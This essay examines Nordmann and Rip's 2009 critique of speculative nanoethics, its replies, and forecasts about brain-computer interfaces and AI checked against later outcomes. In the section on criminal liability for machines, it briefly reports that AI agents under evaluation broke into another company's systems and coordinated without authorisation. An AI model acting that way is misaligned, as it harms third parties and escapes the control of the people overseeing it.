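# Nordmann and Rip's "Mind the gap revisited" and the defence of speculative ethics

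## The 2009 commentary and the dispute over nanoethics

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, and nanoethics is the study of the ethical questions it raises. Nanoethics grew quickly in the 2000s and soon drew criticism from scholars close to the field, including Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. In *Mind the gap revisited*, a two-page article in Nature Nanotechnology, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that ethicists gave too much effort to imagined futures and too little to developments under way. They called this fault speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate that treats technologies that do not exist and may never exist as if they were coming. Other philosophers have defended such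 debate, and the dispute has continued after the excitement about nanotechnology faded. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, warn those writing on the ethics of quantum technologies against the same mistake.

### What nanotechnology promised and who asked for ethics

On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative that would raise federal spending on nanotechnology by 84 per cent in a single year, from $270 million to $497 million (White House, 2000). In his speech at the California Institute of Technology, he asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the Library of Congress stored in a device no bigger than a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size (Clinton, 2000). He added that some of these goals would take twenty years or more.

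In his 2007 essay *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper distinguished two quite different activities that were both called nanotechnology. Most researchers were making new materials, some of which were already used in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers. A tiny group, inspired by the writer Eric Drexler, used computer models to study molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by placing atoms precisely. A machine the size of a microwave oven might then turn raw material into a laptop, and other machines might repair damaged cells and hold off ageing. According to Keiper, the US government was spending around $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology by 2007 and had spent none of it on molecular manufacturing. He complained that in much of the ethical literature, writers moved from discussing one activity to discussing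 the other without noticing.

Legislators contributed to that slide. In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the U.S. Congress ordered a research programme on the ethical, legal and environmental concerns raised by nanotechnology, and required the new research centres to include such work. Congress named two of these concerns, the enhancement of human intelligence and "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". So part of the futuristic agenda that Nordmann and Rip later complained about was written into the statute that funded American nanoethics. According to Shelley-Egan and De Jong, promoters of the technology also wanted ethicists involved, because they remembered how the public had received genetically modified food and hoped to get things right from the start this time.

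The 2009 commentary takes its title from *Mind the gap* (Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer, 2003), which appeared in the same year as the act. In it, three University of Toronto researchers reviewed the literature, government funding and policy documents. They found plenty of money for the science but very little serious published research on its ethical, legal and social implications. "As the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind," they wrote, warning that the lag might derail nanotechnology altogether. (This Peter Singer directed Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics, as Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* notes, and is not the Princeton philosopher.) Times Higher Education's *Getting society ready for nanotechnology* lists questions they wanted people to discuss: privacy in an age of nano-scale cameras, the environmental impact of nanomaterials,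 who would benefit most, and what it would mean to implant nano-scale machines in people. Only some of these questions concerned products then coming to market.

"Mind the gap" called for more ethics partly to protect nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip read it as saying that only closing the gap immediately could prevent a moratorium on nanomaterials. The fear was reasonable, since the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, was calling for one.

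### The exchange before the commentary

Nordmann had been making his case since March 2006, when he spoke at an Oxford meeting on life extension and human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond their present limits. The physicist Richard Jones heard it outside Edinburgh, at the first meeting of a working group on the ethics of enhancement. Jones reports in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann began by telling the group he was not really in favour of studying the subject at all.

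The following year, Nordmann set out the argument in full in *If and Then* (2007). He criticised both supporters and opponents of enhancement because he thought they made an incredible future respectable before arguing about whether to welcome it. He agreed that spectacles, cosmetic surgery and Viagra deserve ethical and political attention, since people can have their effects today. But he objected to debates about unlimited lifespans or direct links between minds and machines, which presuppose breakthroughs that at the time looked possible only in theory.

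His paper came out in the first issue of the journal *NanoEthics*. The same issue carried a paper by Rip and Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher and Rip's colleague at Twente, on the moral arguments that recur with every new technology. Rip and Swierstra's paper appeared two years before the commentary, so it was not a reply to it. Nordmann and Rip did not cite the earlier paper in 2009, but Rip plainly saw a connection. In Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), he cites his work with Swierstra as a case for rethinking how relevant the moral worries of the time were.

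Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, also in NanoEthics. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache*, she worked on human enhancement and new technology. Nordmann had attacked the arguments of several people by name, including Nick Bostrom, the institute's director. In their commentary a year later, Nordmann and Rip cited Roache as a promoter of speculative ethics, for the view that reflection on profound changes should begin as early as possible. She might have disputed the label, since she had concluded that the amount of speculation in ethics does not matter. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, who also took part in the debate, counts her paper among the more nuanced discussions that Nordmann's criticism provoked.

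### The argument of the commentary

By 2009 there was no longer a shortage of ethical work on nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip count a dedicated journal, at least ten monographs and collections, more than a hundred papers and reports, and a wide variety of networks and projects. They remark that nuclear power, information technology and even biotechnology had not drawn ethical activity on this scale. But they argue that a new gap had opened in the opposite direction. Ethicists were now looking too far ahead, to devices that read people's thoughts, and neglecting the more important incremental work in laboratories and clinics.

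Nordmann and Rip give figures for the size of this literature but not for the share of it that was speculative. Their claim that "most" nanoethics was too futuristic therefore rests on their own judgement, though both knew the field well. Keiper had formed a similar impression in The New Atlantis two years earlier, when he wrote that no technology had ever faced such intense scrutiny so early. But he also found environmentalists, consumer groups and business leaders converging on a question that was not futuristic, the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. The gap was probably real among philosophers who wrote about enhancement, and narrower or absent among people who worked on toxicity.

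Nordmann and Rip find it odd that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology, who might be expected to keep ethicists at a distance, were the first to call for ethical debate about it. They explain that the debate benefits the promoters. A philosopher who asks at length whether thought-reading implants would violate privacy makes it more credible that such implants are coming, and the people with the boldest claims gain most from that. Funders also want ethical research that builds trust and anticipates objections. Together these pressures create demand for nanoethics, which ethicists had met with too much speculation.

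This is plausible, but Nordmann and Rip had no room to document it in two pages, and they name no promoter who profited in this way. Some related evidence comes from DEEPEN, a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology that ran from 2006 to 2009. According to Shelley-Egan and De Jong's summary, its researchers found that "responsible development" had become a conversation in which everybody could voice a concern but which led to no decision that would burden anybody. A promoter could easily welcome such a debate. However, Nordmann co-wrote the DEEPEN analysis, so it is not independent support.

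Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics has to involve speculation, and that philosophers have long used hypothetical cases to ask about right and wrong or about human nature. They see a problem when an audience mistakes a hypothetical case for a report on actual developments. They add that social scientists can cause the same confusion by showing the public dramatic visions of the future to get interesting answers about risk. Nordmann had been more generous towards hypothetical cases in 2007. He thought hardly any question was more telling for people who want to understand themselves than whether, given a choice of any body and mind, they would pick roughly the ones they already have. He thought they could discuss this without believing that anyone will ever have the choice, but he objected to presenting such a discussion as foresight.

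Nordmann and Rip then briefly make their two main arguments. The first is that statements make a merely possible future look inevitable when they begin with "if this technology becomes possible" and end with a consequence that demands immediate attention. The second is that ethicists have limited time and money, so time spent on remote possibilities leaves less for questions that may be more important.

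Nordmann and Rip rely mainly on two examples, each of which contrasts a popular imagined technology with a neglected real one. The first imagined technology is a brain implant that reads thoughts. They argue that ethicists who worried about it had overlooked two difficulties. One is that the brain is plastic, meaning that it reorganises itself, so many functions probably have no simple location, and other regions may take over functions once an implant is in place. Predicting what an implant will do would require understanding brain and implant as a single system, which nobody did in 2009. The other is that thought-reading implants depended on linguistics, cognitive psychology, neurophysiology and even the philosophy of mind advancing as fast as sensors and imaging, although these disciplines tend to progress much more slowly.

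Deep-brain stimulation was already in use. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and the current can greatly relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. It can also alter patients' moods and even their personalities, which nanoethicists had mostly overlooked. Nordmann had been harsher in 2007, writing that the treatment works by "performing very small lobotomies" and calls to mind remote-controlled humans more than enhanced ones, even if the patient holds the remote control.

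*Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, a 2021 article in the journal Neuroethics that cites Nordmann and Rip, concerns the same example, deep-brain stimulation (DBS). Evidently some specialists came to think that ethicists had exaggerated this worry too. Claims about how a device affects people can go beyond the evidence even when the device already exists, so a turn to present technology does not by itself keep ethics from being speculative.

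The second example concerns medicine. Enthusiasts promised that nanotechnology would greatly increase the power of diagnosis, and ethicists responded by raising a familiar dilemma about what a doctor should tell a patient who has a detectable disease with no available treatment. Nordmann and Rip first want to know which measurements are causally linked to disease. Until someone has established that, more data about a patient's body are of little use and diagnostic power has not grown at all. Research in genetics had already shown how hard such links are to find, and they expected personalised medicine to remain many years away. Nordmann suspected that the dilemma was popular because it flatters researchers by assuming they will succeed. Nanoethicists had meanwhile paid little attention to remote monitoring, in which sensors report on a patient from a distance, although it was likely to change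 how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

Nordmann and Rip make two recommendations. First, they ask ethicists and social scientists to face a problem they share with policymakers, journalists and nanoscientists, which is how to tell which predictions are plausible enough to deserve reflection and action. Hardly any institutions existed to carry out these "reality checks", as they call them, or to hold people to account for the claims they made on behalf of nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip therefore call for discussion of the quality of promises. Much that is physically possible is not technically feasible, and what benefits one person may not benefit a society. Ethicists could begin with how the media, university press offices and scientists represent the field.

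Nordmann and Rip do not say who should do the checking. Nordmann had been more specific in an earlier unpublished article, which Soft Machines quotes. He wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technology advances exponentially, and he supported a call for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility.

The other recommendation is to speak of nanotechnologies in the plural. The singular encourages talk of the next industrial revolution, while antibacterial surfaces, smaller semiconductors, regenerative medicine and drug design each raise different ethical questions. Nordmann and Rip expect scientists to join a discussion of specific technologies more readily, because they find it hard to relate their own work to grand claims. A case that Keiper describes in The New Atlantis raises a question too specific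 to come up in a discussion of nanotechnology in general. Samsung sold a washing machine that released silver ions to kill bacteria, and environmentalists feared that the silver would go down the drain and kill microbes in the wild. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate the machine as a pesticide, but only because Samsung advertised that it killed germs. Samsung could therefore have escaped regulation by changing its advertisements without changing the machine.

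Nordmann and Rip close by warning of two dangers. Present developments may go unquestioned because nobody is paying attention to them, and worries about the most futuristic visions may cast suspicion on all current research, including work unrelated to those visions. The second danger is to the reputation of the science, which also concerned Mnyusiwalla and colleagues in 2003, though they feared that too little ethics would derail nanotechnology, not that the wrong kind would discredit it.

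## When a possible future is treated as certain

The argument about statements that make a possible future look inevitable takes up a few lines of the 2009 commentary and fills most of *If and Then*. There Nordmann calls them if-and-then statements, and he calls the fault in them "foreshortening the conditional", because the speaker drops the "if" halfway through. In steps, the reasoning goes:

1. If technology A arrives, we shall face question Q.
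2. A is possible.
3. So we must deal with Q now.

Nordmann does not object to the opening conditional, but the conclusion does not follow from it, even with the second premise added. Anyone who wants to defend the conclusion has to say how likely A is, how soon it might come, and why work on Q cannot wait until A is closer.

Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. If medicine could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He considers that conditional legitimate but objects to a shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time becomes complicit in murder. In that version, an open moral question counts as settled and doubt about biology counts as a moral failing, even though nobody can withhold a treatment that does not exist.

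Writers can also drop the "if" less obviously. Nordmann quotes James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, who in half a sentence described enhancement technologies moving from science fiction into the laboratory "and eventually into the marketplace". The bioethicist Arthur Caplan made enhancement seem familiar by describing agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answers that plumbing made the world more manageable for people who stayed as limited as before. Its history is therefore not evidence that technologies for removing those limits are coming.

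### Whether the fault is speculation or a missing probability

People often prepare for things that will probably not happen, for example by insuring their houses against fire. A defender of speculation can therefore agree with Nordmann about the problem but propose a milder solution, which is to state how probable the future is and then decide whether that probability is high enough, given the stakes, to justify work now.

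Nordmann sometimes seems to agree. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (2008), he suggests that people who hear that everything will change might first want to know how likely any particular change is. He also exempts global warming from his criticism, largely because of the evidence. The sentence "if current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades" looks like an if-and-then. But Nordmann points out that it led people to ask whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and that it assumed no breakthroughs in science or engineering. He adds that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. That remark has dated, since in 2023 Tuvalu wrote into its constitution that the state will continue even if it loses its physical territory. Once the evidence for a danger is good, people have reason to think about the "then" as well as the "if".

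Philosophers' thought experiments are exempt from his criticism for a different reason. Readers are not expected to act on them, so it doesn't matter how likely the imagined situations are. Descartes, for example, imagined an evil demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and readers can learn from the case without believing in the demon or preparing for it.

Towards the end of his paper, however, Nordmann rejects the milder cure. He argues that ethicists need not sort plausible scenarios from implausible ones, because they can recognise the reasonable ones by looking at which visions are used to justify research that already has funding. They can then question those visions directly. This spares ethicists much forecasting, but it can miss a technology that few people are yet trying to build. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to his critics, Bostrom granted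 that the overwhelming majority of AI research was then aimed at smaller and more immediate goals. An ethicist who followed Nordmann's rule in 2007 would have found little reason to think about human-level AI. The milder cure seems better, and under it Nordmann's complaint against people who omit the probability still stands.

### Burden of proof, feasibility and intelligibility

Nordmann makes three further charges of varying strength. One is that promoters of enhancement reverse the burden of proof. In 2006, Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord argued that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for how things are. They proposed asking people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would also oppose lowering it. Anyone who opposes both apparently thinks intelligence is now at its best possible level, and should explain why. Nordmann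 objects that people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future then have to justify themselves, while people who warn about global warming have to produce evidence first. He is right about who should bear the burden of proof when the question is whether a technology is coming. But Bostrom and Ord were asking whether enhancement would be good, and someone could fail their test while believing that enhancement will never arrive.

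Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility is more useful. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it. Nordmann borrows a parallel from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who in 2004 distinguished machines that exist only as mathematical objects from devices that someone could build. Urquhart's example of a purely mathematical machine was one that succeeds at the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. The distinction holds, but what is technically possible changes over time, and chatbots now hold conversations that nobody in 2004 knew how to produce.

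Nordmann's most ambitious charge is that the idea of enhancement is unintelligible, because we cannot, strictly speaking, imagine ourselves as other than we are. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and answers that there is no standpoint from which to judge. He thinks enthusiasts avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a technical system with separate traits, such as intelligence and strength, that can each be increased. This is a fair criticism of much writing on enhancement, but it does not show that the idea makes no sense. Nordmann admits that anyone can picture playing the piano like Glenn Gould, provided the improvement comes through practice. If we can recognise the improvement when it comes from practice, we could presumably recognise it when it came from a drug. The charge is also hard to reconcile with his view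 that it is revealing to ask whether we would choose our present bodies and minds. It does not apply to artificial intelligence or brain-reading devices, because we can imagine these without imagining ourselves as a different kind of creature.

### The brain-computer projection and its outcome

Nordmann's most easily checked example comes from the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a computer with brain signals. Completely immobilised patients were using them to spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, their spelling speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and "a similar rate of progress" might bring it close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw in this projection the influence of Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every two years.

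The arithmetic is looser than either the minutes or Nordmann suggests. He counts 40 bits as five letters, or 8 bits a letter, so the patients were producing about one five-letter word a minute. At 150 words a minute, natural speech would require 6,000 bits a minute. A rise from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years is a factor of 20, or about 2.1 a year. If that growth compounds, the devices reach natural speech around the start of 2013 and transmit about 36,000 words a minute by 2020, which is absurd. If progress is linear, the rate rises by 9.5 bits a minute each year. It then reaches about 173 bits a minute in 2020, a little over four words, and doesn't reach natural speech until the 2630s.

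The workshop's date fits a doubling every two years, but neither of the two calculations. Seven doublings between 2006 and 2020 would give 128 words a minute. The workshop's minutes include no calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but it supports Nordmann's suspicion.

For a long time, straight-line forecasts worked well. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a 2019 review of communication aids, cites a finding that most brain-computer interfaces still produced fewer than 20 letters (160 bits) a minute. Researchers then changed the method. Before 2020, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, people with implants picked letters from an on-screen keyboard by moving a cursor or clicking. Newer systems record from the part of the brain that controls the muscles of the face and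 mouth, and decode what the person is trying to say.

Speeds jumped in 2023, when *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words a minute from a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, although the system got almost a quarter of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. The 2025 review gives a record of 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reported high accuracy with an unrestricted vocabulary. In a follow-up, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a paralysed man who used an implant at home for nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of the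 words right. It was less reliable in daily use, where 53 per cent of his sentences were entirely correct at the first attempt.

So the projection was wrong about 2020, and even in 2026 this man communicates at about a third of the 160 words a minute of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was right that the spelling devices would not lead to speech. But he also argued that progress towards speech-like communication of thought could not begin until philosophers and scientists had settled questions about what a thought is and where it exists. A thought has meaning, he reasoned, and on some theories it exists among many minds and not inside one brain. Engineers have since made much progress without settling those questions. Their software estimates, every 80 milliseconds, which speech sound the person is attempting, and a language model assembles the sounds into words.

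Private thought has turned out to be closer to attempted speech than one might expect. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implants and decoded sentences that three of them only imagined saying. The word error rate was 14 to 33 per cent with a 50-word vocabulary and 26 to 54 per cent with a 125,000-word vocabulary. To look for inner speech they had not asked for, the researchers told two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without mentioning silent counting. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. When participants thought freely about a favourite film quotation or food, the output was mostly gibberish.

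Kunz and colleagues treated this as a privacy problem and tested two remedies: training a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and adding a lock that opens only when the user silently says a keyword. Surgery may not always be necessary. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that used magnetic scans from outside the skull to reconstruct sentences as volunteers typed them. On average, it got 29 per cent of the characters wrong.

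Legislators have also acted. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover. Engineers and lawmakers are now working on the worry about machines that read minds, which Nordmann and Rip still used in 2009 as an example of misplaced attention. Current devices remain far from reading a person's thoughts at will, but privacy is already a practical question because even partial decoding can reveal something the user meant to keep private.

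### Criminal liability for machines

Nordmann's list of if-and-then statements includes one about artificial intelligence: if machines become more and more capable of acting on their own, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible. He attributes the proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson "and many others", and criticises it only by including it in the list.

The "if" has largely come true. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that this "time horizon" has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks. More autonomy has also brought more serious misconduct. In July 2026, AI agents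 that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) found that large numbers of them had coordinated without authorisation.

The "then" has not followed. California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made such an attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI*. Under existing law, the state could pursue a human organisation, so it had no need to put a machine on trial. This shows a weakness in the original statement that is unrelated to forecasting. Even if machines were certain to act more independently, it would not follow that anyone should prosecute them.

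People nevertheless now debate whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, though the argument is now more about rights than about punishment. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with humans than from fighting them. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from granting AI legal personhood. Catholic World News (October 2026), in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that month that giving AI rights or personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, had suggested that machines with general intelligence might be more appropriately viewed as persons, and predicted that the debate would grow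 intense as such machines came closer.

### Bostrom on human-level AI by 2050

Nordmann's other AI example comes from *Welcome to a world of exponential change* (2006), where Bostrom wrote that to assume AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". He argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", so it is important to consider that intelligent machines may arrive within fifty years. Nordmann calls this an inference "from lack of certainty to equiprobability" and compares it to a creationist's demand for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

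That reading is unfair. Bostrom says that two assumptions are equally unwarranted, not that two outcomes are equally probable. A doctor who puts the chance of a serious illness at one in five should assume neither that the patient has it nor that the patient doesn't. The comparison with creationism fails too, since biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution and nobody in 2006 had comparable evidence against human-level AI by 2050. Nordmann then restates the argument as saying that we should take something seriously merely because nobody has proved it impossible. This is closer to Bostrom's argument, but "could well" means more than "is possible". Nordmann's complaint does have a basis, because Bostrom relies on those two words instead of stating a probability.

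Bostrom had given reasons elsewhere. The passage appears almost word for word in his 2000 essay, where it introduces an argument about hardware and software, and his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had already made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century. In the reply to his critics, he stated his thesis as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within fifty years. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, took uncertainty about timing to mean giving some real credence to both early and late arrival, though not necessarily equal credence.

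Bostrom's case for 2050 relied partly on extrapolation, which Nordmann distrusted. In his 2000 essay, Bostrom put the processing power of the human brain at no more than 100 billion million instructions per second, and used Moore's law to predict that the best supercomputer would reach that level before 2019. The American machine Summit did so in 2018, if one counts its floating-point operations as instructions. His extrapolation held up better than that of the 2006 workshop, as one would expect. The workshop extended two measurements, taken four years apart, over the next fourteen years, whereas Bostrom extended a pattern of repeated doubling that had lasted half a century by less than two decades, in an industry that used the trend to plan its products.

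His predictions about software were less accurate. He expected researchers to copy the brain's methods, or perhaps to scan a frozen brain with nano-machines and simulate it. Today's leading systems instead came from training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text. But he did foresee a machine that learns rather than one that programmers fill with explicit rules, and he allowed for approaches nobody had thought of yet.

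METR's figures don't show when AI will match humans at all kinds of tasks, because they come largely from software tasks and a model passes at a given length if it succeeds half the time. METR also reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, but the brain-computer minutes are a reason to be careful about extending such a curve far beyond the measurements. Still, with twenty-four years left until 2050, leaving human-level AI out of a forecast is a much bigger assumption than it was in 2006.

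### What hindsight can settle

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a past probability was sensible. Someone who in 2006 gave human-level AI by 2050 a one-in-ten chance may have judged the evidence of the time well, and so may someone who gave it one in two. Comparing forecasters fairly requires many forecasts, including those that failed. A defender of speculation who remembers only the AI examples from Nordmann's list will overrate speculation. Nobody has conquered ageing, and nobody has built the molecular factories that some enthusiasts expected within twenty to fifty years, though that period has only just begun to run out.

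Nordmann's stronger claim was that human-level AI "remains incredible" and that considering its consequences draws attention away from the present. Progress since then has made his confidence in this claim look misplaced, and some reasons to doubt it were already in print when he wrote.

A forecast can come true without the early attention to it having done any good. To find out whether it did, one would have to trace later decisions back to the early writing and consider what people would have done without it. The proposal to make machines criminally liable anticipated a real development, but it played no visible part in California's response to the attack of July 2026.

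## Whether speculation wastes ethicists' attention

A writer can state the "if" of a forecast openly, give it a sensible probability, and still waste time on it. Nordmann and Rip aim this charge at the editors of a 2007 collection on nanoethics, who thought that raising an irrelevant concern costs less than being caught unprepared. They answer that the editors left out the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same time and money. Nordmann had already made the point at the meeting outside Edinburgh, where, according to Soft Machines, he called ethical concern "a scarce resource". The argument has three premises:

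1. Ethicists have limited time and money.
2. Speculative work uses time and money that would otherwise go to present issues.
3. Present issues would repay them better.

The argument's conclusion is that ethicists should speculate less. Hardly anyone disputes its premise that time and money are limited, but the other two premises are open to question. A philosopher who stops writing about immortality may write about Kant instead, which would not help patients monitored remotely by sensors.

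Three bioethicists at the University of Otago, King, Whitaker and Jones (2011), give the fullest version of the argument in *Speculative Ethics*. They treat the matter as one of distributive justice, because famine, exploitation and unequal health care continue while philosophers reflect on imaginary problems. But if ethicists should be working on famine instead, most work on the ethics of present nanotechnology is hard to justify too. Their evidence that attention is scarce comes from stem cell research, where ethicists argued so much about the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. But researchers were already destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, so ethicists were neglecting these issues for another present issue, not for a speculative one.

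### Roache's reply and its critics

Roache granted in 2008 that ethical attention is scarce, but denied that speculation wastes it. She used "ethicist" for anyone whose job is to decide how to prepare for scientific developments. Much of what such people think about will never happen, and most of it is mundane. King and colleagues summarise her main argument roughly as follows. Some future possibilities may bring great harm or great good. We ought to find out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and this takes ethical judgement. So we ought to give ethical thought to future possibilities.

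On this view, ethicists who wait for a technology to arrive leave scientists to choose their aims without guidance, and can only deal with the problems afterwards. Roache's examples include carbon capture and the selection of embryos without genetic disorders. King and colleagues object that both respond to problems people already had, but concede that someone had to imagine the solutions and judge which were worth pursuing. Roache concludes that ethicists should ask what is most valuable, and not settle for asking what is nearest or most likely.

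Roache supports this with three cases, and King and colleagues dispute each one. One is a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because of an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth. Roache used it to illustrate that preparing for a very unlikely event can be the best course if the event is bad enough. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. By the same reasoning, one could ban all chemical synthesis, since some new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

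The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also discusses the collider. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson (2020) calls Roache's passage a "mere possibility argument", which draws a conclusion about whether to take an action solely from the fact that it may lead to some outcome. Such an argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, because he loses nothing by putting it down. Most decisions are different, and Hansson points out that anyone can construct an unlimited number of such arguments on either side. The ones people hear are a small selection, and a biased one if only one side has passionate campaigners.

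The label does not quite fit Roache, who weighs a small probability against a large harm, but Hansson's point about selection still applies to her. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) treats such experiments as more worrying than Hansson does and calls the collider scientists' safety arguments naive. Yet, like Hansson, it asks people to look for rival hypotheses with similar expected harm before they let a tiny probability sway them. Hansson considers the collider scare settled, because particles from space with at least as much energy constantly strike the Earth. Somebody had to examine the scenario to establish that, but the work was fairly short, and physicists were better placed to do it than ethicists.

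Roache's second case is a child trapped in a cave. Rescuers will probably not find the child alive, but we would be horrified if they refused to try for that reason. King and colleagues suggest that the rescue may be worthwhile whatever its outcome, since parents need to know that the state will not abandon their children. They then extend the example to include other children in other caves, with too few rescuers to reach them all at once. In that case, it seems reasonable to begin where the chances are best.

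Rescuers can choose by likelihood alone only if the same number of lives is at stake in each cave. Suppose one cave holds a single child, with an even chance of rescue, and another holds a thousand children, with one chance in a hundred of saving them all. The first rescue saves half a child on average and the second saves ten. Roache's point is that rescuers who went by likelihood alone would choose the wrong cave.

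Her remaining case is antibiotic resistance. Doctors still had drugs that worked, so she regarded the loss of all antibiotics as a future problem that a preference for present problems would exclude. King and colleagues answer that resistance was already killing people. They cite an analysis of 31 articles from 1980 to 2000, which found that patients infected with MRSA, a resistant form of a common bacterium, were more likely to die than similar patients with the treatable form. Resistance is therefore a poor example of a purely future problem, but King and colleagues accept the principle behind it, since they agree that it would be right to prepare for total resistance even if a new kind of antibiotic brought no benefit today.

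Nordmann and Rip also object, more generally, that if some unlikely possibilities deserve attention, someone must decide which, and that this would require ethicists to imagine and evaluate every possibility. This standard is too strict, since nobody surveys every present problem before choosing one to work on. A rough sorting is enough for future problems too.

King and colleagues take what they call the middle ground. They argue that speculation has a legitimate place in ethics, but that ethicists should weigh it against present issues and start with a preference for the present. Roache admits that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the starting point. King and colleagues want ethicists to justify speculative projects, while Roache distrusts the usual judgements of what is socially beneficial because fads and prejudice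 influence them.

In their commentary, Nordmann and Rip do not answer Roache's argument and reply only that resources are limited, which she had granted. Their comparison of deep-brain stimulation with thought-reading implants is reasonable for 2009, but Roache herself recommends choosing the more valuable of two issues. Her test favours the present-day technology in this example, which is no reason to reject the test.

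### An example in numbers

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on:

value of the work = probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm that the work averts

The figures below are invented, and the units of harm could be anything, such as the number of people injured.

| Issue | Probability | Harm | Share averted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
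| Speculative | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Speculative, less likely | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Speculative, more likely | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Speculative, more likely, but early work averts less | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

At a probability of 1 per cent, the two issues are worth the same. At 0.1 per cent the present issue is worth ten times as much as the speculative one, and at 10 per cent the reverse is true. Reasonable people's estimates for a technology decades away often differ by more than that, so they can agree on the formula and still rank the issues in opposite orders.

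The share of harm averted matters as much as the probability, and it is probably harder to estimate. Ethicists who start early know little about the form a technology will take. If their work averts 0.01 per cent of the harm instead of 0.1 per cent, the smaller share cancels the gain from a tenfold rise in probability.

Ethicists could also postpone work on the speculative issue. Suppose that this work would avert 0.1 per cent of the harm if done now and 0.08 per cent if done in ten years. Starting now would then avert only an extra 0.02 per cent of the harm, and at a probability of 1 per cent the expected benefit of not waiting is 2, not 10. Waiting is harder to justify when people already suffer the harm. This supports giving some preference to present harms, except where early choices are hard to reverse.

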